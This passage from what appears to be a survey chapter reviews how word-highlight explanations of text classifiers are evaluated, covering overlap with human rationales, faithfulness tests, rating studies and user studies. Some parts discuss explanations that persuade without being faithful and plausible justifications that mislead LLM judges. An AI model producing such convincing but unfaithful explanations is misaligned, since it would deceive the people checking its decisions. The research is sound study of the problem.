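Jiang and colleagues had people write down their reasons and highlight only the words that mattered most to those reasons. On average, the written reasons mentioned only 57% of the highlighted words. Many highlights covered a whole clause when the reason concerned a few words in it. Letting people highlight by dragging across the text may have encouraged this, since an earlier study found that agreement rises when people have to click each word.

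Some of the missing words may appear in the reasons as paraphrases. Still, a method that highlighted exactly the 57% found in the reasons would have perfect precision but a token F1 of only about 0.73, because it would lose points for omitting words that nobody gave as a reason.

People can also mark the same words for different reasons. Three annotators highlighted only "metaphor" and "simile" in a pair of sentences, then chose three different labels because they disagreed about how metaphors and similes are related. In an example from *LITEX*, two people marked "sweatshirt" and "tank top" to justify the same label. One reasoned that people don't usually wear the two together, and the other that nobody wears a tank top in Alaska. The highlights in both examples would get a perfect overlap score.

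### Whether a model can use the marked words

In 2020, Carton and colleagues reversed the usual comparison by testing human rationales as if a model had produced them. They measured sufficiency and comprehensiveness on all six datasets with four kinds of classifier. RoBERTa was the most accurate, but on five datasets the marked words preserved its predictions less well than they preserved the predictions of much simpler classifiers.

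Sometimes the annotator was at fault. One person marked an album's release date but not its title to support a claim that the album came out in 1997. Another marked one insult in a comment and missed a second, so deleting the marked words hardly affected the prediction. In other cases the model was at fault. "Sits" and "laying" are enough to show a person that two descriptions of the same man conflict, but the model lost nearly all its confidence when given only the marked words.

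A model's default answer can also distort these scores. Carton and colleagues correct for this by measuring how much of the full text's effect the marked words recover. Suppose a classifier gives its label a probability of 0.90 for the full text, 0.50 for a blank input and 0.60 for the marked words:

share recovered = (0.60 − 0.50) / (0.90 − 0.50) = 0.25

The classifier still favours the same label, but three-quarters of the text's effect has gone.

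They also deleted random words from the human rationales to see how quickly sufficiency fell. In the three datasets with a single text to classify, sufficiency fell slowly, mostly because people had marked several phrases that expressed the same verdict. A short highlight containing one of those phrases may be enough for the decision and still have low recall against the human rationale.

RoBERTa classified some datasets more accurately from the marked words than from the full text. Wagner and Foster (2023), in *Investigating the Saliency of Sentiment Expressions in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis*, found a similar gain with BERT on reviews of restaurants and laptops. The task was to classify the opinion expressed about one aspect, such as the service. Accuracy was 84.6% with full sentences and 90.1% when BERT was trained and tested only on the words people marked as expressing that opinion.

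Part of this gain comes from information that the annotators added. When BERT saw the opinions about every aspect of a sentence, accuracy was 87.5%, so the marks had helped by showing which opinion was relevant. Neutral sentences that express no opinion have no marked words, so BERT could also have learned to read an empty highlight as a label code for "neutral", this time supplied by people.

These were all older models. Brandl and Eberle tested four newer language models and found that the words a model named as its reasons were at least as faithful as the words people marked.

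### Language models' highlights and people's

Brandl and Eberle also measured how well the models' own choices agreed with people's, using only texts that the models had classified correctly. The ranges cover the four models:

| Task | Kappa with human rationales |
|---|---|
| Sentiment of English film-review sentences | Mostly 0.4–0.6 |
| Forced labour: physical and sexual violence | 0.27–0.41 |
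| Forced labour: excessive overtime | 0.21–0.48 |
| Forced labour: abusive conditions | 0.19–0.27 |
| Forced labour: abuse of vulnerability | 0.12–0.17 |
| Climate claims | 0.12–0.24 |

Agreement is highest where the label has its own vocabulary, and the short review sentences also leave fewer words to choose from. Agreement also varied by language, with kappa falling to just over 0.3 for some models on Danish and Italian translations of the reviews.

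The models' score of 0.24 for climate claims is less poor than it looks, because pairs of people reached only 0.36 on the same material. That 0.36 is a better benchmark than 1, although the comparison is rough because the models were scored against an average of several people's marks.

High agreement didn't mean high accuracy. Gemma 3 agreed best with people overall, but it was the least accurate of the four models at detecting forced labour.

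### Keeping the disagreement

When several people mark a text, researchers usually keep only the words that at least half of them chose. Muscato and colleagues argue that this discards real differences of judgement. In one of their examples, a post insults people who support immigration. Two annotators called it hate speech and the third called it merely offensive. These are some of the words they marked:

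| Word | Annotators who marked it | Majority vote | Any annotator | Graded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "immigration" | 3 | ✓ | ✓ | 1.00 |
| "illegal" | 2 | ✓ | ✓ | 0.67 |
| "idiot" | 1 | | ✓ | 0.33 |

Only the annotator who chose "offensive" marked "idiot", the clearest insult in the post, so the majority vote drops it. The word may well be why that annotator chose "offensive".

Muscato and colleagues trained BERT models with each kind of mark. These are the token F1 scores for one training method, which pushes the model's attention weights towards the marked words:

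| Marks used in training | English | Portuguese |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0.651 | 0.745 |
| Any annotator | 0.612 | 0.556 |
| Randomly sampled words | 0.635 | 0.535 |
| Graded, better of two loss functions | 0.681 | 0.655 |
| Graded, worse of two loss functions | 0.474 | 0.322 |

These figures only partly support their conclusion that graded marks and other alternatives to the majority vote generally give better results. Graded marks did best in English, but the majority vote was clearly best in Portuguese, where the annotators had agreed more, leaving less disagreement to preserve. The choice of loss function mattered more than the choice of marks. In English, random words did almost as well as the majority vote, so a gap of three points doesn't mean much, especially as each result comes from a single random seed.

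The case for storing every annotator's marks is stronger than that for training on them, because a developer can compute a majority vote later but can't recover the individual marks from it.

### Whether to train for resemblance

Overlap with the words people mark works well as a screening test for highlights. A highlight made of commas or web addresses will have very little overlap, and a developer can check thousands of texts in minutes. People disagree, however, about whether to train a system to score well on overlap.

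Jacovi and Goldberg object that scoring highlights against the words people mark rewards persuasion. If the classifier's decision is wrong, they argue, a convincing highlight makes an innocent mistake more like a lie. They would let readers judge whether the classifier's steps make sense after learning what those steps were.

Their imaginary selector that shows "disappointed" while "Iran" drives the decision is a product of such training.

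Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection*, provide measurements that bear on this objection. They introduced the attention method that Muscato and colleagues later reused. It adds a penalty for the difference between BERT's attention weights and the human marks, and the most heavily weighted words then serve as the highlight. These are the results on the English posts:

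| | Ordinary BERT | Trained on human marks |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.690 | 0.696 |
| IoU F1 | 0.130 | 0.539 |
| Token F1 | 0.497 | 0.651 |
| Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | 0.447 | 0.417 |
| Sufficiency (lower is better) | 0.057 | −0.013 |

IoU F1 quadrupled while token F1 rose by less than a third, as one would expect if many highlights had moved past the 0.5 threshold. The highlights resembled human ones much more closely and were somewhat better at preserving the prediction on their own, but removing them affected the prediction slightly less than before. This shows that highlights can become much more human-like without becoming correspondingly more faithful, though it isn't evidence of deception.

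#### Changing the classifier instead

Resck and colleagues reply that they train only the classifier, never the explainer. Their extra loss compares the human-marked words with random selections from the same text. If g is the classifier's raw score for the correct label, then with two random selections:

rationale loss = −ln( e^g(marked) / (e^g(marked) + e^g(random 1) + e^g(random 2)) )

With invented scores of 2 for the marked words and 1 and 0 for the random ones, the fraction is 0.67 and the loss is 0.41. The loss falls as the marked words' score rises relative to the random ones. Training minimises a weighted sum of this loss and the ordinary classification loss, and the researchers chose among versions trained with different weightings of the two.

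The improvements in plausibility were mostly small. Plausibility here means how well LIME's scores ranked the marked words above the others, on a scale from 0 to 100. On hate speech, DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, gained 1.1 points of plausibility and lost 0.8 points of accuracy. A simpler classifier based on word counts gained 7.0 points of plausibility but lost 9.4 points of accuracy.

It is less clear that the classifier's reasons changed. DistilBERT's sufficiency improved by 0.25, but training on the marked words alone would make it more confident on such fragments anyway. Its comprehensiveness got worse by 0.03.

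Resck and colleagues ran no separate study with people because, they argue, it would only repeat the annotation. That seems wrong, since annotation shows which words people would choose, while a separate study could test whether a highlight helps them understand the classifier.

The distinction between training a classifier on human rationales and training the highlighter on them is still sound. Training the classifier on them is a legitimate way to try to make it decide for better reasons, and deletion and replacement tests can check whether it worked. But training the highlighter on them makes the highlights look right whether or not the classifier has changed.

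### What a low score can mean

A highlight can score low because it marks a different number of words than people did. When Wagner and Foster compared LIME and a gradient method with people's marks, overlap peaked at about 60%, with half of each sentence highlighted. It rose above 80% when each highlight was as long as the human rationale, so much of the apparent disagreement was about how many words to mark.

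In some of the remaining cases, the classifier was right to differ from people. One review says, "I love where it is located but the service leaves much to be desired". A person asked about the service would mark "leaves much to be desired". The classifier also needs the word "service" to tell which of the two opinions to report, so it would be a mistake to penalise the highlight for including it.

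| Possible cause of a low score | Check |
|---|---|
| The highlight and the marks differ in length | Highlight as many words as the person marked |
| People marked whole phrases, including small words | Ignore function words in both selections |
| People marked only some of the evidence | Report precision and recall separately, and read the extra words |
| People disagree with each other | Score one annotator against another on the same texts |
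| The classifier needs words that people take for granted | Ask whether a person could do the task without them |
| The attribution method is inaccurate | Compare its highlights with random words in a deletion test |
| The classifier relies on a spurious cue | Replace the word, then test on text from another source |

It makes sense to work down the table in order, because the checks on length, phrasing and human agreement use only the existing marks and don't require running the classifier again. If the score is still low after these checks, the next step is to examine the words that people didn't mark. In the newsgroup messages, these would have included "Posting", which a method trained to match people's marks would have learned to leave out.

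## Asking people to rate explanations

Overlap scores can't show whether a highlight makes sense to anyone. In the review with the thin plot, for example, "acting is" scored as high as "truly superb". In a rating study, people see the highlight and say what they think of it. Their answers are evidence of how plausible the highlight is, but not of how faithful it is to the classifier.

### Setting up a rating study

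Crowd workers can judge highlights in film reviews, but judging them in specialised texts requires experts in the field. In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026) had four legal experts write the guidelines for rating highlights in court cases. The experts labelled twelve pilot cases separately, discussed their disagreements and revised the guidelines, partly to agree on what it means for a highlight to "support" a conclusion.

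Raters can see a highlight inside the full text or on its own. If the full text is visible, they may fill in the gaps in a broken highlight without noticing, so showing the highlight alone is a stricter test. They can also rate one explanation at a time or choose between two. Choosing between two makes small differences easier to detect, but it doesn't reveal whether both explanations are bad.

Questions about highlights usually concern one of four qualities:

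| Quality | What the rater decides | A highlight that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Sense | Can I understand these words? | "stated that, based" |
| Support | Do they count in favour of the label? | "slow start", for a positive review |
| Sufficiency | Are they enough to justify the label? | "sued", for a Business article |
| Helpfulness | Do they tell me anything new about the decision? | "nice", for a positive review |

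Here a person judges sufficiency, and their judgement can differ from the classifier's. People also confuse sufficiency with support unless the instructions separate the two. Namazov and colleagues told their rater to judge support first, ignoring any missing information, and then to decide whether the highlight contained more or less everything needed. They had also tried rating each highlighted phrase separately, but dropped this because single phrases conveyed so little. In five trial cases, the experts found that only 13 of one method's 159 phrases supported the outcome.

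Ratings need controls as well. Random highlights of the same length show how highly people rate text just because it is marked, and a group that sees only the label shows whether a highlight adds anything. The sample should also include wrong predictions, to catch highlights that make a wrong label look right. None of the three rating studies below had all of these controls.

### Film reviews

Strout, Zhang and Mooney (2019), in *Do Human Rationales Improve Machine Explanations?*, tested whether people prefer the highlights of a classifier trained on human rationales. They trained two convolutional networks on 1,800 film reviews. Both networks gave each sentence a weight and classified the review from the weighted sentences. One learned its weights only from the reviews' labels, as a form of attention. The other also learned from sentences that people had marked as reasons for a review's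 label, and its weights estimated how likely a person was to mark each sentence. Each network's highlight was the three sentences with the highest weights.

Crowd workers saw two copies of a review in random order, each with the predicted label and a different highlight. They chose the copy whose highlighted sentences better supported the label, or answered "equal". A question with a known answer screened out unreliable workers, and at least two of the remaining workers had to agree for a verdict.

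| Comparison over 166 reviews | Preferred A | Preferred B | Equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: trained on human rationales; B: attention | 43% | 20% | 36% |
| A: attention; B: random sentences | 57% | 16% | 27% |

Strout and colleagues didn't report the workers' reasons, but their examples suggest one. For a favourable review, the network trained on rationales ranked "the performances are absolutely breathtaking" first. The attention network's top sentence described part of the film's plot, about the limits of New York society.

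Random sentences were at least as good as attention in 43% of the reviews. This is less surprising than it sounds, because an average review had 32 sentences and people marked about eight of them as reasons. The chance that three random sentences include at least one of those eight is:

1 − (24/32 × 23/31 × 22/30) = 0.59

Without this control, the attention highlights might have received credit for what any three sentences would convey.

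Both networks had labelled all 166 reviews correctly. Strout and colleagues also looked at reviews that both had labelled wrongly, and noticed that the network trained on rationales tended to highlight sentences supporting the wrong label, while the attention network more often highlighted sentences supporting the correct one. There were too few cases to be conclusive, but if the pattern is real, the highlights that people preferred would make the classifier's mistakes harder to notice.

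### Court cases

Namazov and colleagues trained a legal version of BERT to predict whether the European Court of Human Rights had found a violation. They extracted highlights with two methods, MaRC and ISR. MaRC adjusts a mask over the text until the visible words are enough for the prediction and the hidden ones are not, while favouring short, connected passages. For ISR, Namazov and colleagues adapted the flexible method of Chrysostomou and Aletras to select several phrases of at least five tokens each.

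One legal expert marked passages by hand in ten cases, knowing that the Court had found a violation in each. Five cases concerned the right to a fair trial and five the right to private and family life. Another expert, who did not know the cases, then read the highlights from all three sources without the surrounding text and judged each of the 30 sets for support and sufficiency.

The table compares the expert's verdicts with sufficiency and comprehensiveness as measured on the classifier, both rescaled so that higher is better.

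| Highlights | Measured sufficiency | Measured comprehensiveness | Cases that failed both of the expert's tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.25 | 0.45 | Not rated |
| ISR | 0.28 | 0.62 | 9 of 10 |
| MaRC | 0.61 | 0.78 | 7 of 10 |

MaRC scored best on the classifier, but the expert rejected most of its highlights. Ten cases are too few to rank the two methods when one failed seven times and the other nine.

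The expert complained mainly that the highlights were incomprehensible. Many were broken phrases, such as "stated that, based", or parts of dates. Others stopped just before or after an important legal term. The expert described ISR's highlight for one case, a dispute over a Moscow flat, as random words that made no sense.

All 25 fragments in that highlight contain a full stop, and more than half contain a paragraph number, as in ". 19 . on 16". This looks like the problem of structural tokens, so removing paragraph numbers before ranking the words might improve the ratings more than a new attribution method would. The expert's comments make this diagnosis possible, since the verdict "insufficient" could have many causes.

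The expert judged the hand-marked passages far more sufficient than the extracted ones. The hand-marked passages were whole paragraphs or long unbroken stretches that kept events in order, yet they contained fewer words in total than MaRC's highlights. The comparison was probably not blind, because in the published examples the hand-marked passages have normal capital letters, while the extracted ones are in lower case with markers for unreadable characters. Also, only one person gave the final ratings. More raters would have been expensive, since each case took about an hour in the training phase and the expert work cost thousands of euros.

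### Fake product reviews

*Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* reports the largest of the three studies, in which 166 online shoppers, not counting another 26 people who failed attention checks, compared word highlights with written reasons. Each participant spent at least two minutes on each of six product reviews, with both explanations on the screen. They answered 13 questions per review on a five-point scale, from one format being "much better" to the other being "much better".

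In the table, 2 is the strongest possible preference for written reasons, 0 is no preference and −2 is the strongest possible preference for highlights. Effort scores are reversed, so a positive score means written reasons took less effort.

| Quality | One of the statements | Mean score | Correlation with satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | "I am more satisfied with the explanation" | 1.33 | – |
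| Understandability | "I found the explanation easier to understand" | 1.31 | 0.99 |
| Trust | "The explanation increased my trust in the system's decision" | 1.22 | 0.95 |
| Decision support | "The explanation helped me make a better decision" | 1.20 | 0.93 |
| Persuasiveness | "The explanation influenced my opinion about the review more" | 1.04 | 0.88 |
| Effort | "I had to put more effort into making sense of the explanation" | 0.83 | 0.35 |

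Participants called the written reasons clear, detailed and human-like. Many found the highlights arbitrary, and one asked for a short note beside them explaining why the words were relevant. A few liked the highlights because they were quick to read. Some found the written reasons too long or repetitive, and several wanted short reasons combined with a few highlights.

According to the paper, this result does not show that highlights fail in general. Genuine and fake reviews use much the same vocabulary, and people judge them by qualities such as tone, balance and consistency, which no single word conveys. Highlights should work better for sentiment or topic classification, where individual words are often good evidence.

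The written reasons and the highlights differed in format and also came from different classifiers. ChatGPT 5.0 classified the reviews and wrote the reasons. Its instructions drew on interviews about what makes shoppers suspicious, and also asked it to be convincing and trustworthy. The study didn't measure faithfulness, so the written reasons may have done better partly because they matched what people already believed.

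Such reasons can be persuasive but weak. For example, one explanation was that a review contradicted itself because the writer had bought the toy for a daughter's Christmas and a son's birthday, but a parent could easily buy it twice. The explanation also cited awkward punctuation, which the highlights couldn't have marked because the copy of the review used for highlighting had none.

### One overall impression

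In the fake-review study, satisfaction and understandability had a correlation of about 0.99 after allowing for random noise in individual answers. Participants who preferred one format on one question preferred it on nearly all others. Psychologists call this a halo effect, in which an overall impression determines the answers to supposedly separate questions.

The satisfaction and understandability scales had a correlation of 0.99. A standard check treats two scales as separate only if each is more closely tied to its own questions than to the other scale. The ties to their own questions were 0.87 for satisfaction and 0.84 for understandability, so the questions didn't measure two separate qualities. Each scale had good internal consistency, but this only shows that the answers to its questions were correlated.

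The six significant results are therefore closer to two findings: people preferred the written reasons and found them somewhat less effort. Effort was the only quality that correlated only weakly with the others (0.21 to 0.35). The side-by-side format may have strengthened the halo effect, since a participant could pick a favourite and mark the same side throughout.

A person may rate an explanation as highly understandable only because they liked it. They can like a highlight of trivial words because it is short and obvious.

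### Explanations with no content

People can also like an explanation that gives them no information. In a 1978 experiment, Langer, Blank and Chanowitz found that people asked to put up with a small inconvenience would accept an uninformative reason. They proposed that people think carefully about a reason's content only when something prompts them to. A paid rater with nothing at stake may have no such prompt.

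Two recent studies compared empty explanations with useful ones and with no explanation, and asked participants for ratings on seven-point scales. The explanations in both were sentences rather than highlights. In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025), crowd workers practised chess puzzles with a program that recommended moves. Workers given an empty explanation read that the move was the most advantageous, which they already knew from the recommendation. In a useful explanation, they read that the move attacked the king and a rook at once.

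Ratings from the 96 people who answered the survey did not differ significantly between the three groups, either for satisfaction or for how much the program's explanations had helped. People who had received useful explanations did better on later puzzles than those who had received empty ones, so the ratings did not reflect a real difference. Shymanski and colleagues had also predicted that empty explanations would be more satisfying than none, but the ratings did not show this. They suspect the explanations annoyed people because the rest of the screen blurred whenever one appeared.

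With about 30 people in each group, finding no difference is weak evidence that none exists. *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025), by the same researchers, used a larger sample and a better test. Its 189 participants chose the best age for someone to start claiming American Social Security payments. An empty explanation was that filing at 70 would produce the most benefits. A useful one was that the person would live long and should file later to receive larger monthly payments.

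This time, Shymanski and colleagues tested for equivalence, which means testing whether any difference is smaller than a limit set beforehand, in this case half a point.

| Rating | Empty compared with useful | Empty compared with none |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the program | Equivalent (p = 0.048) | Not asked |
| Satisfaction with the practice session | No significant difference, equivalence not shown | No significant difference |
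| Power of the explanations | No significant difference, equivalence not shown | Not asked |

The one equivalent result deserves caution. It is based on three statements, only one of which was about the explanations. The other two were about enjoying the program or working with it, and someone could enjoy the program but find its explanations useless. People who did better on the test also gave higher ratings for the practice session and the explanations, so these ratings may partly reflect how well people thought they had done.

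Together, the two studies show that satisfaction ratings can fail to distinguish an empty explanation from a useful one, but not that people are more satisfied with any explanation than with none. Other evidence is also mixed. Shymanski and colleagues cite a study by Eiband and colleagues, in which empty explanations raised trust in a food recommender as much as real ones did, and one by Nourani and colleagues, in which meaningful and meaningless heat maps on images had different effects on people's confidence.

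Highlights may be harder to fake than explanations written as sentences, because a reader can see at once that "the case 4. the" means nothing. An empty highlight is more likely to be a word like "nice", which makes sense and supports the label but gives little information. A rating study should include some highlights like this to check whether its questions can detect them.

### Language models as raters

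Since expert ratings are expensive, researchers have tried replacing the expert with a language model. Namazov and colleagues had three older open-weight models rate the 30 sets of court highlights, either with instructions alone or with four of the expert's ratings as examples. The table gives the agreement between the models' ratings and the expert's, measured by Cohen's kappa.

| Model | Sufficiency, no examples | Sufficiency, four examples | Support, no examples | Support, four examples |
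|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.12 |
| Mixtral | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| Gemma 2 (27B) | −0.03 | 0.20 | −0.23 | 0.15 |

Even the best figure is very uncertain (95% interval 0.05 to 0.71). All three models rejected the fragments about the Moscow flat, so they can identify at least some nonsense. When the examples used a more polished version of the expert's comments, Mixtral and Gemma agreed closely with each other on sufficiency (kappa 0.87), but much less with the expert (about 0.2).

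Newer models show a similar pattern. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 write legal reasoning about freedom-of-expression cases. Three senior law students and three language models (GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7) scored how comprehensive the reasoning was. The models agreed with each other more than the students did, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.41 compared with 0.09. Each model's scores correlated with the students' average at only 0.16 to 0.33.

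Raina and colleagues conclude that the models are consistent but not a valid substitute for people. The second half of that conclusion is less secure than it sounds, because the students' average is itself a noisy target. They were within one point of each other 87% of the time, but nearly all their scores were near the top of the scale, which leaves little variation to predict. Treating 0.09 as the reliability of one student gives a rough upper limit for any rater:

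reliability of three students' average = (3 × 0.09) / (1 + 2 × 0.09) = 0.23

highest expected correlation = √0.23 = 0.48

GPT-5.5's 0.33 is about two-thirds of this limit. On conciseness, the models' ratings agreed with one another no better than the students' did (0.08 for the models, 0.11 for the students). The students' and models' ratings also put the three ways of prompting GPT-5.4 in the same order, so a model's average scores may be useful for comparing methods even when its individual scores are not.

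A model's ratings depend heavily on the question it is asked. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar, 2026) studies written explanations of refused requests. In one, a family is told that it can't have public housing because its assets exceed the limit. This is true, but reducing its assets would not help, because the family also owns a suitable home, which is enough for a refusal by itself. Judges passed nearly every explanation when asked whether the stated reasons were correct. When a strong model was asked instead whether acting on the explanation would work, its answers tracked the correct ones, which Arunkumar had computed from the rules.

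Plausible explanations can also mislead models that act as raters. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 14 models to judge answers to questions about images. The models rejected 42.4% of the wrong answers when they saw no explanation, but only 29.7% when an ordinary justification was attached. They also accepted more of the correct answers, so accuracy fell by less than two points on average. Empty explanations made the models slightly more likely to reject an answer, so a control with only empty explanations would not have revealed the problem.

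The safest use of a model rater for highlights is to screen out unreadable fragments before people see them. Anyone who wants to use its ratings for more than that should first compare them with human ratings of the same kind of text, including some examples the classifier got wrong. Questions with a checkable answer are better than questions about overall quality.

### A questionnaire for highlights

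The questionnaire below takes its separate questions on support and sufficiency from the court study and adds questions about trivial words. Raters answer questions 1 to 5 on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

| Rater sees | Statement or question |
|---|---|
| Highlight only | 1. I can understand these words without the rest of the text. |
| Highlight and label | 2. Taken together, these words count in favour of the label. |
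| Highlight and label | 3. These words alone are enough for me to conclude that the label is right. |
| Full text, label and highlight | 4. The highlight tells me something about the decision that the label alone does not. |
| Full text, label and highlight | 5. I understand why the program chose this label. |
| Full text, label and highlight | 6. Which marked word is least useful, and what important word is missing? Why? |

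"Nice" should do well on the first two questions and badly on the fourth. If the reader has a foil in mind, question 2 can be whether the words favour Business over Sci/Tech. A group that sees no highlight answers only question 5, so all the groups can be compared on that question. There is no question about satisfaction because the answers would mostly repeat the overall impression.

Each text needs several versions: the method's highlight, a random one of the same length, a person's highlight and a deliberately obvious one such as "nice". All should use the same typeface, capitals and punctuation, so raters can't guess the source. Each rater sees only one version of a text, and at least three people rate each version. About a quarter of the predictions should be wrong, without the raters knowing which.

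The analysis can then follow these steps:

1. **Decide in advance what counts as a difference.** Choose the main question, for instance question 4, and the smallest difference worth acting on, such as half a point.
2. **Check agreement between raters.** Report a chance-corrected measure together with the share of ratings within one point of each other, because either can mislead when most scores are high.
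3. **Check whether the questions are distinct.** If the answers to two questions have a correlation above about 0.85, combine them and report one result.
4. **Compare the method with the random and obvious highlights.** If the obvious ones do just as well on question 4, the questionnaire has failed to detect trivial words, or the method's highlights are no better.
5. **Test for equivalence before calling two methods equally good.** A non-significant difference is not enough.
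6. **Report wrong predictions separately.** High scores on question 3 for wrong labels are a warning that the highlights make mistakes convincing.
7. **Sort the answers to question 6 by type of fault**, such as broken phrases, paragraph numbers or words that repeat the label.

Ratings from the same person are not independent, and the analysis has to allow for this. The fake-review study treated its data as 996 separate ratings, although they came from 166 people who each judged six reviews. If one person's ratings had a correlation of 0.5 with each other, an invented but reasonable figure, the effective number would be:

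996 / (1 + (6 − 1) × 0.5) = 285

The preference for written reasons was large enough to remain after this correction, but a difference of a few tenths of a point might not be. A mixed-effects model handles the problem directly by estimating how much raters and texts vary. When raters simply choose between two highlights, a developer can count one verdict per text. In the film-review study, 106 verdicts favoured one highlight over the other, and about 72 of these (68%) went to the network trained on human rationales. The 95% interval is roughly 59% to 77%, so the preference is real, but its size is uncertain.

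## Measuring whether highlights help people

People can sincerely call a highlight helpful even when it doesn't improve their performance. To test whether it helps, a researcher has to give people a task and count how often they get it right with and without the highlight. Three kinds of task are common, and each suits a different use of a highlight.

| Task | Question for the participant | Use it tests |
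|---|---|---|
| Guessing the output | What did the classifier answer? | Debugging a classifier, or working out how to dispute its decision |
| Noticing errors | Is the classifier's answer right? | Knowing when to take its advice |
| Deciding | What is the right answer? | Taking advice in order to decide better |

Highlights that help people with one task may not help them with another. For example, a developer who sees "Posting" highlighted can predict what the newsgroup classifier will do with similar messages, but the word doesn't help the developer decide whether a message is about atheism.

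### Guessing the classifier's output

Nguyen (2018), in *Comparing Automatic and Human Evaluation of Local Explanations for Text Classification*, tested the first task, forward prediction, on film reviews and on newsgroup messages about Christianity and atheism. Crowd workers read a text with 10 or 20 highlighted words and guessed the label a small neural network had given it, whether or not that label was correct. Some highlights came from attribution methods, and others were random words. The workers gave 15,300 answers in total.

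On film reviews, workers guessed correctly 52% of the time with random words and 87% with the best method, which scored each word by the effect of deleting it. These averages include both texts the network labelled correctly and texts it mislabelled. The table separates the two groups for ten-word highlights.

| Texts | Random words | Words chosen by deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, network right | 57% | 92% |
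| Film reviews, network wrong | 47% | 81% |
| Newsgroup messages, network right | 66% | 73% |
| Newsgroup messages, network wrong | 51% | 74% |

The real highlights added only 7 points for newsgroup messages that the network labelled correctly, probably because people could often reach the same answer by reading the message. They added 23 points for messages it labelled incorrectly. A study that used only correct predictions would have missed most of the benefit.

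Nguyen had no group without highlights, which makes the randomly highlighted words a doubtful baseline. The network had labelled 62% of the sampled film reviews correctly, so a worker who ignored the highlights and judged every review correctly would have matched the network's label 62% of the time. Workers who saw random highlights matched it 52% of the time. The random highlights may have misled them. If so, part of the gap between real and random highlights comes from the random ones lowering scores.

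Nguyen also replaced some of the ten words in a gradient-based highlight with random words from the same kind of text. Replacing two words lowered correct guesses from 86% to 80%, and replacing eight lowered them to 65%. This is a rare measurement of how much trivial words reduce readers' accuracy, although each random word also replaced a useful one.

Accurate highlights sometimes misled workers too. For a review that the network wrongly called positive, the highlighted words included "hair", "unhappy", "quentin" and "clint". The network had learned to associate the two names with praise, but most workers guessed "negative". The highlights showed them that the names mattered, but not which label the names supported. Nguyen suggests also showing how often each highlighted word occurs under each label.

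### When the highlight gives away the answer

In Nguyen's study, people guessed the classifier's output for the same text that the highlight explained. Someone who sees "terrific" highlighted can guess the label from that word alone, without learning anything that would apply to the next review.

In one of the three tasks in *Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification* (Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni, 2019), participants saw only three fragments of a text and guessed its class. A guess was correct if it matched the network's prediction, even when the network was wrong. Confident correct guesses scored 1, confident wrong guesses scored −1, and unsure guesses counted half. Fragments chosen by LIME averaged 0.69 on product reviews and 0.70 on scientific abstracts, while random words scored 0.06 and 0.07. When the network was wrong, LIME still scored 0.64 on both datasets,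 so its fragments often led participants to the wrong label. This could help a developer find the fault but mislead someone who wanted advice.

Treviso and Martins (2020), in *The Explanation Game*, took the idea further by training an explainer to pick words from a text so that a simple program, standing in for the reader, could predict the classifier's label from them. Since training could easily produce a code in which certain words merely stood for labels, Treviso and Martins barred the explainer from picking stop words and, by the end of training, gave it the classifier's label only 20% of the time.

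They then replaced the program with two people, who saw the selected words in shuffled order for 200 film reviews. Given an average of 2.7 words per review from the trained explainer, the people recovered the classifier's answer 96.75% of the time, compared with 89.25% for the best of the other methods. But they named the review's true label 89.25% of the time, just one percentage point more than with the best of the other methods.

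The safeguards may not have been enough on a second task, deciding how one sentence relates to another. The program recovered 93.5% of the classifier's answers from the trained explainer's words, but people recovered only 58.0%. With words chosen by ordinary attention weights, the two figures were much closer, at 76.5% and 72.0%. The explainer and the program had probably learned to use signals that meant little to people, so a program is a poor substitute for human readers in this kind of test.

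#### Testing on new texts

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, prevented the leak by explaining one set of texts and testing people on another:

1. Participants study 16 examples with the classifier's outputs but no explanations.
2. They predict the classifier's output for new texts.
3. They study the same 16 examples again, now with explanations.
4. They predict the outputs for the texts in step 2 again.

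The improvement from step 2 to step 4 is the estimated effect of the explanations. Hase and Bansal also balanced the texts so that participants couldn't succeed by guessing the true label, and required an answer for every text. In a second version of the test, participants saw a text with its output and explanation, then predicted the output for an edited copy.

The participants were 32 students who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. Across both versions, they correctly predicted 62.7% of the classifier's outputs for film reviews before seeing explanations. LIME's top five words and their weights raised this by 1.0 percentage point, and the best of the five methods, which combined several kinds of explanation, raised it by 3.8 points. Neither gain was significant. LIME did help with a classifier that predicted people's income from a table of personal details, raising accuracy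 by 11.3 points.

This is weak evidence that highlights are useless for text, because the 95% interval for LIME is about −9 to +11 points. Reliably detecting a five-point gain from this baseline would take roughly 1,400 independent answers in each group, but the LIME result for text is based on 190. Any gain could also include a practice effect, since participants studied the examples and answered the questions twice.

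A larger study, *Perceived System Predictability* (Schuff, Adel and Vu, 2026), also found no improvement. It used a sentiment classifier that adds up fixed scores for positive and negative words. The displayed word scores were the real basis of each decision, so the poor result can't be blamed on unfaithful explanations. The classifier also made systematic mistakes that a careful reader could learn, such as calling "Wasn't good..." positive because it mishandled negation and contractions.

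The 200 participants saw 20 example predictions, then predicted the output for new sentences. Depending on their group, they saw the examples with coloured words, bar charts or no explanation, and some could also try out their own sentences. The format of the explanation did not significantly affect how often they predicted correctly. However, as in the review with "quentin" and "clint", the colours showed how much each word counted but not which label it supported. Testing colours that show both would be a sensible next step.

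### Making a better decision

Detecting fake hotel reviews is a good test of whether highlights help people decide, because people do little better than chance on their own. Lai and Tan (2018), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, used a simple classifier that classified 87% of held-out reviews correctly. Groups of 80 crowd workers received different kinds of help, and each worker judged 20 reviews.

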